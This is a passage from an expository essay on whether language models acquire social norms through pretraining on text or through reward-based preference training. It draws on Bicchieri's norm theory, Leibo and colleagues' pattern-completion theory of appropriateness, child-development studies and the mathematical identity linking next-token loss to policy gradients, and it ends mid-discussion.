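# Does language-model pretraining teach what is expected, or reinforce responses?

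## The claim, its rival and what would tell them apart

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the start of a story, it computes how probable each possible next word is, picks one, and repeats. Developers build such models in two broad stages. They first train the model to predict an enormous body of mostly human writing. Then people or other programs score its answers, and the developers adjust it towards the answers that score well. After both stages, models produce text that fits the social rules of many kinds of situations, and either stage could be the reason.

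Suppose a language model is given a story in which a phone rings in a quiet library, and it continues with the embarrassed owner switching the phone off. One explanation is that the model has learned what is expected in a library, because it has processed many scenes, signs, complaints and apologies involving libraries, and these make that continuation probable. The rival explanation is that the model once produced considerate continuations like this one, they scored well, and training strengthened them. The continuation would then be closer to a drilled habit, with no knowledge of libraries behind it beyond what the drill required.

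In *The Silence of the Library*, the psychologists Aarts and Dijksterhuis proposed a similar idea about people. They suggested that people store situational norms as associations between environments and behaviour, so that the environment alone can trigger the behaviour. They showed participants pictures of environments and measured how readily the fitting behaviour came to mind and what the participants did. Such an association is compatible with either explanation of the model's story, because its existence doesn't show how it formed.

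### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers cut text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and have the model assign a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. They then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token the writer actually used slightly more probable. They repeat this over a vast amount of text. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, describes the result as a model "induced by guessing words in a very large body of text". Nobody rates anything at this stage, and the model's own writing is not used. One can still ask whether the next-token loss, the penalty for a bad guess, is mathematically a kind of reward.

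Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever document it is given. If the document is a question about phones in libraries, the model may answer it or may write four more questions, since its training text also includes lists of questions.

Post-training covers all training after pretraining. It commonly starts with imitation, in which developers collect answers they like and train the model to predict them, by much the same method as in pretraining. In preference training, the model generates answers, people or other models rate them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm or a related method adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more probable. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, stress that the most powerful systems of the time all learned by imitating human language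 at scale and did not emerge from reinforcement learning. That is a fair description of pretraining, but chat assistants also go through preference training, so a finished assistant's good manners are poor evidence about where those manners came from.

Here, a reinforced response is a behaviour that became more likely because reward followed when the learner produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes reinforcement learning similarly, saying that agents change their probabilities of choosing one strategy over another according to the payoffs they have just received. Preference training fits the definition directly, but predicting ten thousand scenes in which a librarian glares at somebody does not obviously fit it, because the glare is directed at a character in the text and the model only had to predict it.

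A learner that runs on reward can still act differently in different situations. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) treats behaviour as the completion of learned cultural patterns, but it also describes a family of habit-based theories in which the learner stores an estimate of how much reward a particular action has brought in a particular state. Such a learner could silence phones in libraries and let them ring at home, so sensitivity to the situation does not by itself refute the rival.

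### What a social norm is

The word "expected" can refer to what people will probably do or to what they are supposed to do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri built her account of social norms on both. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she considers a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P consists of people who meet two conditions:

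- Contingency: the person knows that R exists and applies to situations of type S.
- Conditional preference: the person prefers to conform to R in S, provided that she believes (a) that enough of P conforms, and (b) that enough of P expects her to conform.

Belief (a) is an empirical expectation. Belief (b) is a normative expectation when it concerns what others think she ought to do. Bicchieri allows a variant of (b) in which the others may also sanction her, where a sanction is any expression of approval or disapproval, from a frown to a prison sentence. Some people conform only when sanctions are possible, while others conform because they accept the expectation as legitimate. Bicchieri also restricts S to mixed-motive situations, where individual and common interests conflict. In the reading room, for example, I would like to take my call while everyone else keeps quiet, but all of us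 prefer general silence to general chatter.

"Conditional" means that I would stop wanting to silence my phone if I came to believe that other readers no longer silence theirs, or no longer expect me to. Brushing one's teeth is not conditional in this way, since Bicchieri brushes hers whether or not she expects others to. An observer also cannot find norms by counting how often people behave in a certain way. Her example is the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied. They repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help which they would then have to repay. A norm of reciprocity shaped their behaviour even though they avoided situations in which they could comply with it.

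Bicchieri also unintentionally supplies an argument for the reinforcement side. Observers can't see a prohibition when everyone obeys it, and she holds that unwritten ones, such as not staring at passers-by, "can only be learned by trial and error". If so, a learner that only ever predicts text should miss them. But her example is a newcomer to a foreign country who observes behaviour. Text also records what people say they believe and expect, for instance in letters home, advice columns and arguments after someone breaks a rule. On Bicchieri's own account, one needs those beliefs and expectations to tell prohibited behaviour from behaviour that just doesn't occur. How many unwritten rules are discussed enough in text to be learned from it is an empirical question.

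A language model may not have beliefs or preferences. But Bicchieri offers her definition as a "rational reconstruction", not a description of what passes through people's heads, and she thinks people mostly follow norms automatically, on cues from the situation. We can therefore test whether a model's output changes when the stated expectations change, without settling whether it has beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory on which people conform only from fear of sanctions cannot distinguish following a norm from an obsession or an entrenched habit. We can't make that distinction either if we know only that a model reliably silences the phone, so some such test is necessary.

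### Predicting, judging, acting and being bound

A model could relate to the library norm in four ways. It might predict the norm, giving high probability to the owner switching the phone off. It might use the norm to judge, answering no when a user asks whether letting the phone ring was all right. It might act on the norm, for example by muting a phone it controls at the library door. Or the norm might bind the model, which would then be obliged to comply and accountable for any breach.

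What people predict, what they approve of and what they do can all differ. Bicchieri describes a culture where bribery is widespread even though the law forbids it and many individuals condemn corruption, so knowing what someone condemns is a bad guide to whether he will pay a bribe. She also cites interviews with Oregon landlords in the early 1970s, who all said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. Conversely, *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) presents evidence that models can follow social norms when the prompt lists them but lack strong knowledge of the same norms when it doesn't. A model's compliance with a stated rule is therefore weak evidence that training taught it the rule.

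Whether a system is bound by norms is a separate question. Schlangen distinguishes norm conformance, which is acting in accordance with norms, from norm participation, which is treating norms as reasons that one can offer, request and challenge. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, goes further, arguing that to undertake a commitment is to occupy a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and that no behavioural evidence can establish that a system occupies it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a system does not understand its reward signal as a reason and cannot reflect on whether to accept it. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) concludes that developers can configure AI systems to follow rules but cannot build them to be governed by norms.

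Schlangen's criterion is at least partly testable, because participation shows in how a speaker responds to a challenge. Fenoglio's is untestable by design. If he is right, no experiment on training could show that a norm binds a model, and neither explanation of the library story would show it either. A system could have learned in great detail what people expect in libraries and still be answerable to nobody. Experiments on training bear on how a model predicts, judges and acts.

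### Five predictions

If pretraining teaches what is expected, a model should have knowledge of norms before any reward. A base model should already assign a higher probability to a reader silencing a ringing phone than to the reader letting it ring, and the difference should be larger in a library than in a railway station. If the knowledge comes from reward instead, the base model should show little of this pattern and preference training should add it. Two things can distort this comparison. A base model may fail a quiz only because it does not treat questions as something to answer. Recent web text also includes the output of assistants that had preference training, so a recent base model may have learned reinforced responses from that text.

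The knowledge should also come in degrees and vary with context. Some libraries have cafés or children's corners, some readers are surgeons on call, and a room may hold one other reader or forty. A model that learned from descriptions of these situations should give intermediate probabilities to intermediate cases. Strengthened responses should carry over more crudely, staying firm in situations that resemble those raters scored and becoming erratic elsewhere. A reward learner can store different values for different states, so the informative cases are those that no rater is likely to have seen.

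If a model learns what to expect, it should also learn by watching others. When three readers take calls aloud and nobody looks up, its expectation of quiet in that room should weaken, whereas a pure reward learner has to wait for consequences of its own. A recent experiment goes partly against the expectation account. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed language models as newcomers in simulated cafés and shops whose other inhabitants were subject to a hidden rule. The 50 rules were arbitrary (which door to leave by, what shape of queue to form) so that the models couldn't rely on familiar conventions. Breaking a rule was possible, but a red X then marked the offender for everyone to see. After 200 steps, the researchers froze the newcomer's stated belief about the rule and tested it in fresh episodes. The strongest model completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of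 them. Models sometimes corrected themselves after their own sanctions, but made poor use of other inhabitants' sanctions and compliance.

That result is about in-context learning, though it looks like reinforcement. The prompt changes the model's behavior while the weights stay fixed. The result concerns new rules, and the main comparison used post-trained models, so it cannot show which stage taught the old rules. It does count against the more ambitious idea that pretraining gives a model a general skill for learning expectations by observation.

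We should expect what is common to differ sometimes from what is approved. In research on littering, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguished what most people do from what most people approve of, and noted that the two can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Bicchieri and Erte Xiao with the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. The experimenters told some players what earlier players had done, some what earlier players thought one ought to do, and some both. Each kind of information influenced choices when the two agreed, but only the information about what others had done had an effect when they conflicted.

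Phones do ring in libraries, though hardly anyone approves. A model that learned both facts should keep them separate, whereas a rater's score is a single number that doesn't record how common the behaviour is. A third possibility is that models learn what is common and miss what is enforced. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer model joined a debate among models that shared their reasoning only with participants who followed an unstated rule, such as including a certain symbol. The established models also had quirks that nobody enforced, such as using the made-up word "velmish". The newcomer copied the quirks along with the rule, and the set-ups that followed the rule better also copied more quirks. Penalising needless imitation did not solve the problem. This too is in-context learning of new rules, but it casts doubt on the assumption that a model that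 predicts well has learned normative expectations as well as empirical ones.

Finally, if pretraining teaches what is expected, a later reward should have different effects depending on what the context says is expected. Suppose developers take two copies of a model and reward both for letting the phone ring, but one copy's prompts describe a silent reading room and the other's describe a room where staff are testing ringtones. On the simplest reinforcement account, the reward strengthens the same response in both copies, and the response generalizes equally widely. On the expectation account, the first copy has learned to continue the story of someone who ignores the rules, so it might also ignore rules about queues, borrowed books and tax returns, while the second has learned about ringtone tests. A more careful reinforcement theorist will reply that the prompt is part of the situation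 to which the reward attaches. She would still find it hard to explain a difference between the copies in situations that share neither the act nor the wording with the training.

Both explanations could be partly right. Pretraining might supply the ability to predict and judge, while preference training determines which of a model's many possible behaviors are its defaults. Raters may also teach some norms almost from nothing, such as how an AI system should decline a request, because there is little precedent in older human writing. Explanations of human norms can be mixed too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that sanctions may matter a good deal while a norm is developing and much less once it is established. The order would be reversed in a language model, which would be exposed to other people's expectations first and rewarded afterwards.

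## Theory: behaviour as the completion of learned cultural patterns

The fullest theoretical case that prediction can produce norm-following behaviour is a theory about people. Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, set it out at length in 2024 and reworked it in a shorter paper in 2026. They model a person as an actor whose brain contains something like a large language model that has already absorbed a culture. The actor decides what to do by predicting what someone like itself would do next, and nothing in the model acts as a reward. If the theory works, prediction and examples from a culture are enough to produce behaviour that varies with the situation and responds to other people's conduct and disapproval. The expectation account of language models depends on the same result.

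The theory is meant to be judged by its usefulness, a standard taken from the philosopher Richard Rorty, and not as a claim about what people are really like. The questions that its actor answers are a modelling device, not a claim that people run through them in their heads.

### From observation to action

At each step, the actor receives an observation in text and responds with an action in text, like a player in a tabletop role-playing game. In between, it fills a workspace, a temporary list of sentences relevant to the decision. Some of these come from memory. The actor forms a query from the workspace's contents and retrieves the stored sentence most similar to it. Others come from the prediction network p, a language model trained on a large body of text. The actor prompts p with a question, such as how Alice is feeling, and adds the continuation to the workspace, where it becomes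 context for everything that follows. Finally, the actor prompts p for what the person does next, carries out that action and stores the whole episode in memory.

Write o for the observation and z₁ to z_K for the sentences added to the workspace. The action a is then a sample from

p(a | φ(o, z₁, …, z_K))

where φ is a framing function that turns the workspace into a prompt. The weights of p stay fixed while the actor decides. Leibo and colleagues also assume that adults who share a culture have nearly the same p, so that in most of their models people differ only in what they remember.

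In an example from Leibo and colleagues, Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table, and her memory records that she is hungry and likes apples. When the actor asks what Alice does next, p will probably continue that she eats the apple, and so she eats it. If her memory also holds a request from her friend Bob to save him the apple, the likely continuation changes to the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden also makes the banana more likely. They expect the ban to have a stronger effect than Bob's request, and it would come up on many occasions involving apples, while the request matters only for this one. Nobody assigns a number to Bob's friendship or to breaking the rule. The added sentences change the prediction because p learned from text in which friends usually honour such requests and people usually obey such bans.

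If the banana is replaced with a plate, the actor needs no memory that plates are inedible, because the weights of p already make eating one very unlikely. Changing that would probably take an explicit memory that this particular plate is edible. An extra question can also affect what the actor does. If the actor first asks how long it is until Alice's next meal, and p generates the answer that there is a feast in an hour, doing nothing becomes more likely.

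The authors expect these continuations but did not measure their probabilities. In the library story, the knowledge that readers silence their phones would be in p, like the knowledge that the plate is inedible in this example, while a sign on the door would come in through the observation.

### Two ways of deciding

Leibo and colleagues call the series of questions an actor answers before acting a decision logic, and they contrast two of them. In the first, which they associate with economics, the actor lists the options, works out the consequences of each and then asks, "Which option has the highest expected value?" They take the second from James March and Johan Olsen, who studied how organisations make decisions. Here the actor identifies what kind of situation this is and what kind of person they are, then asks, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" When the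 phone rings in the library, an actor using the first logic weighs the value of the call against the likely embarrassment. An actor using the second recognises a reading room, recalls being a reader and does what readers do.

Both procedures run on p, so in this theory calculating expected value is itself a cultural pattern. People learn it in communities such as economics and engineering. Leibo and colleagues point out that a reviewer in these communities will reject a paper that violates the axioms. A person who calculates expected value to choose a mortgage might never think of doing so at a funeral.

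The paper cites research on bow makers among the Hadza, who hunt for most of their meat with these bows, to show that skilled behaviour does not require such calculation. The makers systematically lacked knowledge of some of the trade-offs in bow design. When asked to justify a design, most appealed to Hadza custom or to what the elders had taught them.

That is good evidence against a maker who reasons from physics to the best bow, but much weaker evidence against reinforcement. A maker whose elders praised his good bows and laughed at his bad ones for ten years might also make excellent bows that he couldn't explain. Leibo and colleagues class both planning and habit as rational choice, because the modeller has to specify a reward for either. But the rival in the library story acts from habit, and asks neither March and Olsen's question nor the economist's. So even if people seldom calculate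 expected value, they may still be repeating what someone once rewarded.

### Precedent and disapproval

The definition of a convention in the theory comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan: a pattern that people reproduce, and reproduce because of the weight of precedent. English speakers answer the phone with "hello", though almost any word would do, because other English speakers do. Leibo and colleagues turn this into a test by editing the actor's memories. Let a be the usual act in a situation and a′ an act with a different meaning. Take the relevant memories in which somebody did a, and rewrite a fraction f of them so that the person did a′ instead. The actor is sensitive to convention if three conditions hold:

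- When f = 1, a becomes less probable than it was before the edit.
- When f = 1, a′ becomes more probable than a.
- The probability of a′ rises steadily with f.

The paper's example replaces "hello" with "duck duck duck" in an actor's memories of phone calls. If the actor remembers ten calls and we rewrite three, "duck duck duck" should become somewhat more likely the next time the phone rings. If we rewrite all ten, it should overtake "hello". Similarity in meaning is also defined through p. Two phrases are similar in a context if swapping one for the other changes p's predictions by less than a small amount ε on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. "Hi" would presumably count as similar to "hello".

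The edit covers other people's calls as well as the actor's own, but leaves any record of what the actor gained unchanged. A simple habit learner would fail this test because it would keep saying "hello" until "hello" stopped working. The distinction is less clear outside the formal test, because Millikan's idea of reproduction includes fitting in with others by trial and error, as a driver might learn which side of the road to keep to. Reinforcement can therefore be one way a convention spreads.

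Applying the test to a language model raises another problem, because the edit changes only what is in memory. The model's weights may also encode thousands of telephone greetings, and ten altered memories might not outweigh them. For such a convention, the equivalent experiment would alter the training text.

The theory treats a sanction as a piece of information. Take a memory m in which somebody did a, and add to it that somebody else responded with s, giving an altered memory m′. The actor is sensitive to s as a negative sanction if

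p(a | o, m′) < p(a | o, m)

and for a positive sanction the inequality runs the other way. A memory of a librarian glaring at a stranger should make the actor less likely to answer its own phone in the reading room. Conventions and sanctions together give the definition of a norm, which is a behaviour that a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages across a large group of strangers. The actor can thus hold precedents for what people do alongside precedents for how others respond when they do it, and the two need not agree.

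Leibo and colleagues distinguish sanctions from the reward used in reinforcement learning, which the modeller typically supplies as a number and the learner tries to increase. A sanction such as a glare has to be interpreted, and the actor must learn from its culture that a glare expresses disapproval. The 2024 paper retells a story about the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit hosts in northern Canada. She misunderstood their repeated warnings against displaying emotion in public, and they had to use stronger and stronger sanctions to make the point. The target of a sanction also doesn't have to notice it. If I tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, I haven't punished the prime minister, who will never hear of it, but my friend may change their idea of what prime ministers are allowed to do.

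I find the distinction convincing for gossip, where the person who learns from the sanction receives nothing. But the formal definition covers more than the idea behind it. If Bob watches someone eat an apple and remarks that the apples are rotten, his remark meets the definition because it comes from another person and makes eating one less likely, yet it is a warning, not a rebuke. Excluding it requires the verbal definition of a sanction as an expression of approval or disapproval. So even if a glare in a prompt makes an act less likely, the model may not have treated the glare as disapproval.

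The paper conjectures that newcomers to a population will adopt its norms by observing sanctions, including sanctions against others. Newcomers in NormGym did this poorly. The conjecture applies only if newcomers know which actions count as sanctions and have networks close to everyone else's.

### How a stated rule becomes a habit

Leibo and colleagues call norms explicit when they are easy to put into words, as laws and proverbs are. Implicit norms are ones that people apply with ease but cannot state in any agreed form, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. In the model, an explicit norm is a sentence in memory that must reach the workspace to have any effect, whereas an implicit norm is in the weights of p and needs no retrieval.

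Repetition turns explicit norms into implicit ones. Each time the actor retrieves a rule and acts on it, it produces another example of the rule-following behaviour in its setting. Training p on these examples makes the behaviour probable even when the actor doesn't retrieve the rule. Leibo and colleagues call this consolidation, after the process by which memories in the brain come to depend less on the hippocampus and more on the cortex. They model it as fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network. They also describe a test for it, a "virtual lesion" that deletes the memory holding the rule, which would end the rule's influence on behaviour before consolidation but not after.

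A new law can go through this process. People may at first obey it only when someone is there to enforce it, and then, after enough repetition, obey it when they are alone. The two kinds of norm can also conflict. On a road with a posted limit of 65 miles per hour where everyone drives at 75, a driver may follow the sign on a day when she thinks of herself as law-abiding and follow the traffic on a day when she is late. The authors expect implicit norms to prevail in general, and they use this to explain why changing a language model's weights produces a desired behaviour more robustly than asking for it in the prompt.

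Consolidated norms are fast, automatic and resistant to argument, as one would expect of drilled responses, but in this theory they come from repetition alone. The automatic quality of a behaviour therefore supports neither side, which makes reinforced responses hard to recognise by how they look. Reward could still play a part, since something has to determine which episodes train p. If brains replayed successful episodes more often than others, reward would be shaping the network. Leibo and colleagues deliberately don't commit to a training signal. They suggest that predicting the future from the past would be a natural one, and leave what works best to be settled by experiment.

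The comparison with language models is weaker for implicit norms than for explicit ones. A person learns how far to stand from someone by having thousands of conversations, but a text-only model has only what people happened to write about such conversations.

Language also leaves things out more systematically. Leibo and colleagues observe that people usually mention only their first choice ("this is how we do it around here") and not how they would rank the alternatives. Suppose half of a person's social circles favour one extreme and half the opposite, but all of them have the same compromise as their second choice. If the person hears only first choices, they never learn about the compromise, and they learn to go to one extreme or the other. Leibo and colleagues suggest this as one source of polarisation among people. If the same is true of written text, a model could learn that people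 switch their phones off in a library and still be bad at judging the next best option when a surgeon on call has to leave hers on.

### The case against reward

Leibo and colleagues argue that pattern completion can do everything that reward maximisation can, with fewer assumptions. They accept that incentives affect behaviour, and in the 2024 paper they write that both approaches are general enough to account for all the facts.

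A predictor p can imitate a maximiser of r. If p is given a text that states that the goal of a game is to maximise r, describes the current state of the game and ends with a question about what the player does next, a powerful enough p will continue with the move most likely to maximise r, perhaps after some lines of reasoning. The theory can also accommodate a real person's failure to maximise r, on the assumption that either p is too weak or the reasoning went wrong.

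The second half is an appeal to parsimony. Both theories need a network that contains common sense, but a reward theory also needs a reward function, which the modeller has to choose. This is notoriously hard, and a function that suits one study seldom suits many others. Leibo and colleagues compare reward functions to epicycles, the extra circles that Ptolemy's astronomy used to explain the planets' movements.

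The paper also argues that reward theories have trouble explaining where tastes come from. Its example is someone with many happy memories of listening to sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music and few of electronic dance music. She concludes that she must be the kind of person who prefers the folk music, and chooses it next time. Her preference results from her behaviour, whereas a standard reward theory starts with the preference and derives the behaviour from it. Defenders of reward have answers, such as models in which slow evolution creates the preferences that faster learning uses. The paper accepts that these answers work up to a point, but objects to the extra mechanisms they require.

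I think dropping the reward function simplifies the modelling less than it seems to. The modeller no longer has to choose one, but does have to choose Alice's memories, the questions she asks herself and the wording of every prompt. The sentence "Alice likes to eat apples" has much the same effect as a high utility for apples. Leibo and colleagues could fairly respond that such a sentence can arise inside the model from Alice's earlier experiences, while a fixed utility can't. That helps explain how tastes form, but adds little to an explanation of why she ate the apple.

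Leibo and colleagues have a harder time accounting for the human brain. An influential line of neuroscience interprets dopamine, a chemical messenger, as a signal of how far a reward exceeded or fell short of what the brain predicted. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of reward theories often cite this as an advantage, and that pattern completion suggests no immediate role for dopamine. They respond that their theory also has attractive interpretations, in which a weak p resembles a failure of stored knowledge and a faulty chain of reasoning resembles a failure of planning. These interpretations may prove fruitful, but they don't explain the dopamine findings.

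A deeper worry is that a theory which can imitate any rival is hard to refute. The authors concede in a footnote that one can also reduce their concepts, including encouragement and sanctioning, to reward-based ones, though they think this would be a complicated answer to a simple question. If each theory can reproduce the other's predictions, behaviour alone won't decide between them. With a free choice of prompt, pattern completion can produce a miser, a conformist or a rebel, so it rules out very little. It becomes testable once somebody fixes the network, the memories and the questions in advance. One can then check whether rewriting the remembered phone calls changes the greeting.

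Parsimony also counts for less with language models than with people. We cannot list the rewards that shaped a person in childhood, so it makes sense to ask whether we could explain her behaviour without them. The developers of a language model know whether they trained it on ratings. If they did, reward is part of that model's history, even if one could describe its behaviour more simply by leaving reward out. The construction with r still shows that reward-seeking behaviour in a finished model doesn't prove that reward produced it. A model that learned only to predict text might play a reward-seeker when the context calls for one.

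### Where the competent actor comes from

The theory begins with an adult who is already at home in a culture. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach explains less about how individuals develop before they acquire culture, and say that it lets them stay neutral between nature and nurture. This is a reasonable starting point for a theory of social order, but it assumes an answer to the question of whether pretraining teaches what people expect. The 2024 paper stipulates that the network p already contains social and practical common sense and makes choices that reflect fairly sensible and stable preferences. Whether predicting text produces such a network has to be tested on actual networks. Leibo and colleagues predict that a model trained only on material from 1950 would absorb very different norms about gender and authority from one trained on material from 2025, but they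 offer this as an illustration and report no experiment.

Research on children suggests that a learner can pick up a norm without being rewarded for following it. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, experimenters showed children unfamiliar actions without telling them that this was how one does it. They varied whether the adult seemed to be teaching and whether the adult acted as if the action was familiar. Young three-year-olds still inferred a norm, relying only on the adult's apparent familiarity with the action. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found that three-year-olds inferred norms even when the adult had given no sign of one in words or behaviour, and objected when other people broke these supposed norms.

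When a child has never seen an action before, a single observation is all the precedent there is, so a strong effect from it fits the theory well enough. But the children also saw norms where nobody had indicated any, which fits the expectation account less well. The researchers call them "promiscuous normativists" and say that they go from what is to what ought to be. A language model with the same tendency would learn quickly from text but would also tend to mistake what people happen to do for what they approve of.

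Stated norms can also override what a child wants. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) invited 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. The children chose the items they liked, then heard an adult or another child endorse different ones, either as the conventional choice or as a personal preference. They gave up their own choice more often when the speaker presented the alternative as a norm, even when the speaker was a child, so simple deference to adults is an unlikely explanation. The result resembles Alice's response to the ban on apples, where a sentence about what one does changes the action. A reinforcement theorist can still object that by this age children have been praised for years for doing things properly, and may have learned from this to go along with anything that sounds like a rule.

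That objection is harder to make about infants. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured the pupils of 11-month-olds as they watched a group respond to one of its members. The infants showed surprise when the group rejected someone who had behaved like everyone else, and when it accepted someone who had behaved differently. They had evidently formed an expectation about how groups treat conformity, at an age when, according to the paper, infants do not yet respond to norm violations themselves. This supports the view that people first come to understand norms through prediction rather than reward. It is weaker support for the claim about pretraining, because these infants, who could not yet talk, had learned by watching people or were born prepared to learn this, whereas a model starts from random weights and sees only text.

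## Mathematics: is next-token prediction itself a kind of reward?

Pretraining scores a model by penalizing bad guesses. A reinforcement theorist can argue that this score is a reward, so the expectation and reinforcement accounts describe the same process in different words. The algebra is correct, but the score has an unusual form that affects what the model learns.

Take some context, and let p(a) be the probability that token a comes next in text of the kind the model trains on. Let q(a) be the probability that the model gives to a. When the next token turns out to be y, the loss is −log q(y), which is zero if the model was certain of y and grows without limit as q(y) approaches zero. Its average over the text is the cross-entropy:

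CE(p, q) = −Σₐ p(a) log q(a) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the text's true conditional distribution, which is the probability of each continuation given everything before it.

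Suppose that when two people greet each other in accounts of business meetings, the text continues with a handshake 70% of the time, a nod 25% and a hug 5%. Treat each greeting as one token. The table gives the average loss for five predictions in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The last column is for a different learner, which picks a greeting at random according to its probabilities and receives a reward of 1 when its pick matches the text.

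| Handshake / nod / hug | Average loss (nats) | Average earnings at 1 per match |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 25 / 5 | 0.75 | 0.555 |
| 90 / 8 / 2 | 0.90 | 0.651 |
| 98 / 1 / 1 | 1.40 | 0.689 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | infinite | 0.70 |
| equal thirds | 1.10 | 0.333 |

A model that gives the handshake a probability of 98% has a higher loss than one that has learned nothing and gives each greeting a third, because 30% of the time the text contains a greeting to which the first model gave only 1%. The learner that gets a reward of 1 for each match does best by always choosing the handshake. It can still respond to context, and would choose the hug at a family reunion if hugs are the most common greeting there, but remembering the less common greetings wouldn't increase its reward. The expectation account predicts intermediate probabilities for intermediate situations. The cross-entropy loss encourages these,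 but the reward for matches doesn't.

The two learners differ in the probabilities they assign, but their outputs don't always show it. If a developer sets a trained model to output only its most likely token, both learners will produce only handshakes at business meetings. A real model can at best approximate the ideal 70/25/5, because its capacity and its sample of text are limited.

### Prediction written as reinforcement

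The reinforcement theorist's best argument uses policy gradients, a family of methods that developers commonly use in preference training. The model, now called a policy and written π, samples an action a and receives a reward r(a). The algorithm then moves the weights in the direction ∇ log π(a), which makes a more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward. On average the update is

E[r(a) ∇ log π(a)], with a sampled from π.

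Pretraining moves the weights in the direction ∇ log π(y), where y is the token in the text. Write 1[a = y] for a quantity that is 1 when a is y and 0 otherwise. Since ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇ log π(a),

∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y)

= Σₐ (1[a = y] / π(a)) ∇π(a)

= Σₐ π(a) (1[a = y] / π(a)) ∇ log π(a)

= E[(1[a = y] / π(a)) ∇ log π(a)], with a sampled from π.

The last line is a policy gradient with the reward r(a) = 1[a = y] / π(a). *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) derives this identity for pretraining, and *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou et al., 2025) derives it for supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage of post-training. So prediction can be written as reinforcement without approximation.

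But this reward depends on the model's own probabilities. At 70/25/5, the reward is about 1.4 for a matching handshake and 20 for a matching hug. Averaged over the text, the reward for each greeting is p(a)/π(a). If the model has drifted to 90/8/2, the averages are 0.78 for the handshake, 3.1 for the nod and 2.5 for the hug, so training moves probability back to the nod and the hug. At 70/25/5, every average is exactly 1 and the average update is zero. Without the division by π(a), the averages would be 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the updates would favour the handshake until it had all the probability.

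Unlike any rater's score, this reward always averages 1 under the model's own choices, because the model picks y with probability π(y) and then receives 1/π(y). An untrained model therefore gets the same average reward as a perfect one, so training can't be increasing it. The identity holds only because the derivation treats the reward as a fixed number when working out which way to move the weights. Wu, Zhou and colleagues themselves describe the reinforcement reading as "solely" a theoretical lens.

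They also tried removing the division. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies each token's update by the probability the model already gives that token, which amounts to giving a reward of 1 for every match. A token at 5% then gets an update one-twentieth of the usual size. After fine-tuning on 100,000 worked mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 31.58% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 18.01% after ordinary fine-tuning and 15.92% before any fine-tuning. But on factual questions from real users, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while the new method lowered it to 30.14%. The researchers explain that weighting by confidence reinforces the model's existing predictions. The new method also raised some token probabilities sharply and lowered others, whereas ordinary fine-tuning mostly raised the low ones.

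None of these tasks involved norms, and the experiment started from pretrained models. Still, it shows that the factor 1/π(a) matters in practice. If the factual result also holds for social knowledge, a model that learned only from matches would be slow to pick up anything it does not yet expect, such as a library rule that few writers mention.

### Whose text the model learns from

In pretraining, the data also do not depend on what the model does. Suppose the model gives most of its probability to a handshake and the next word in the document is "hugged". The model then predicts the word after "hugged", and the document does not show how the meeting would have gone after a handshake. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) calls such text "passive data" and contrasts it with training in which the reward can depend on the model's outputs. The identity takes an expectation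 over tokens sampled from the model, but ordinary pretraining samples none.

This affects whether pretraining fits the definition of a reinforced response more than it affects what the model ends up knowing. The definition requires that the learner produced the behaviour and that reward followed. Suppose a learner does sample a greeting, compares it with the text and receives a reward of 1/π(a) if they match. By the identity, its average update is the same as in pretraining, so it would also settle at 70/25/5, but much more slowly, because it learns only when it happens to sample the right token. A learner can therefore acquire the full distribution by reinforcement in the strict sense, provided the reward has the right form. *GFT* (2026), which derives the same identity for fine-tuning, calls imitation a "degenerate" case of reinforcement learning, with very sparse reward and high variance.

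Reinforcement learning also resembles next-token prediction. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes it as guess-and-check, in which the algorithm trains the model to predict its own answers, each weighted by its reward. The paper studies next-token prediction followed by reinforcement learning on a task where the model sees a row of numbers, each 1 or −1, and must give their product. Some training examples work out the product step by step, and the rest state only the result.

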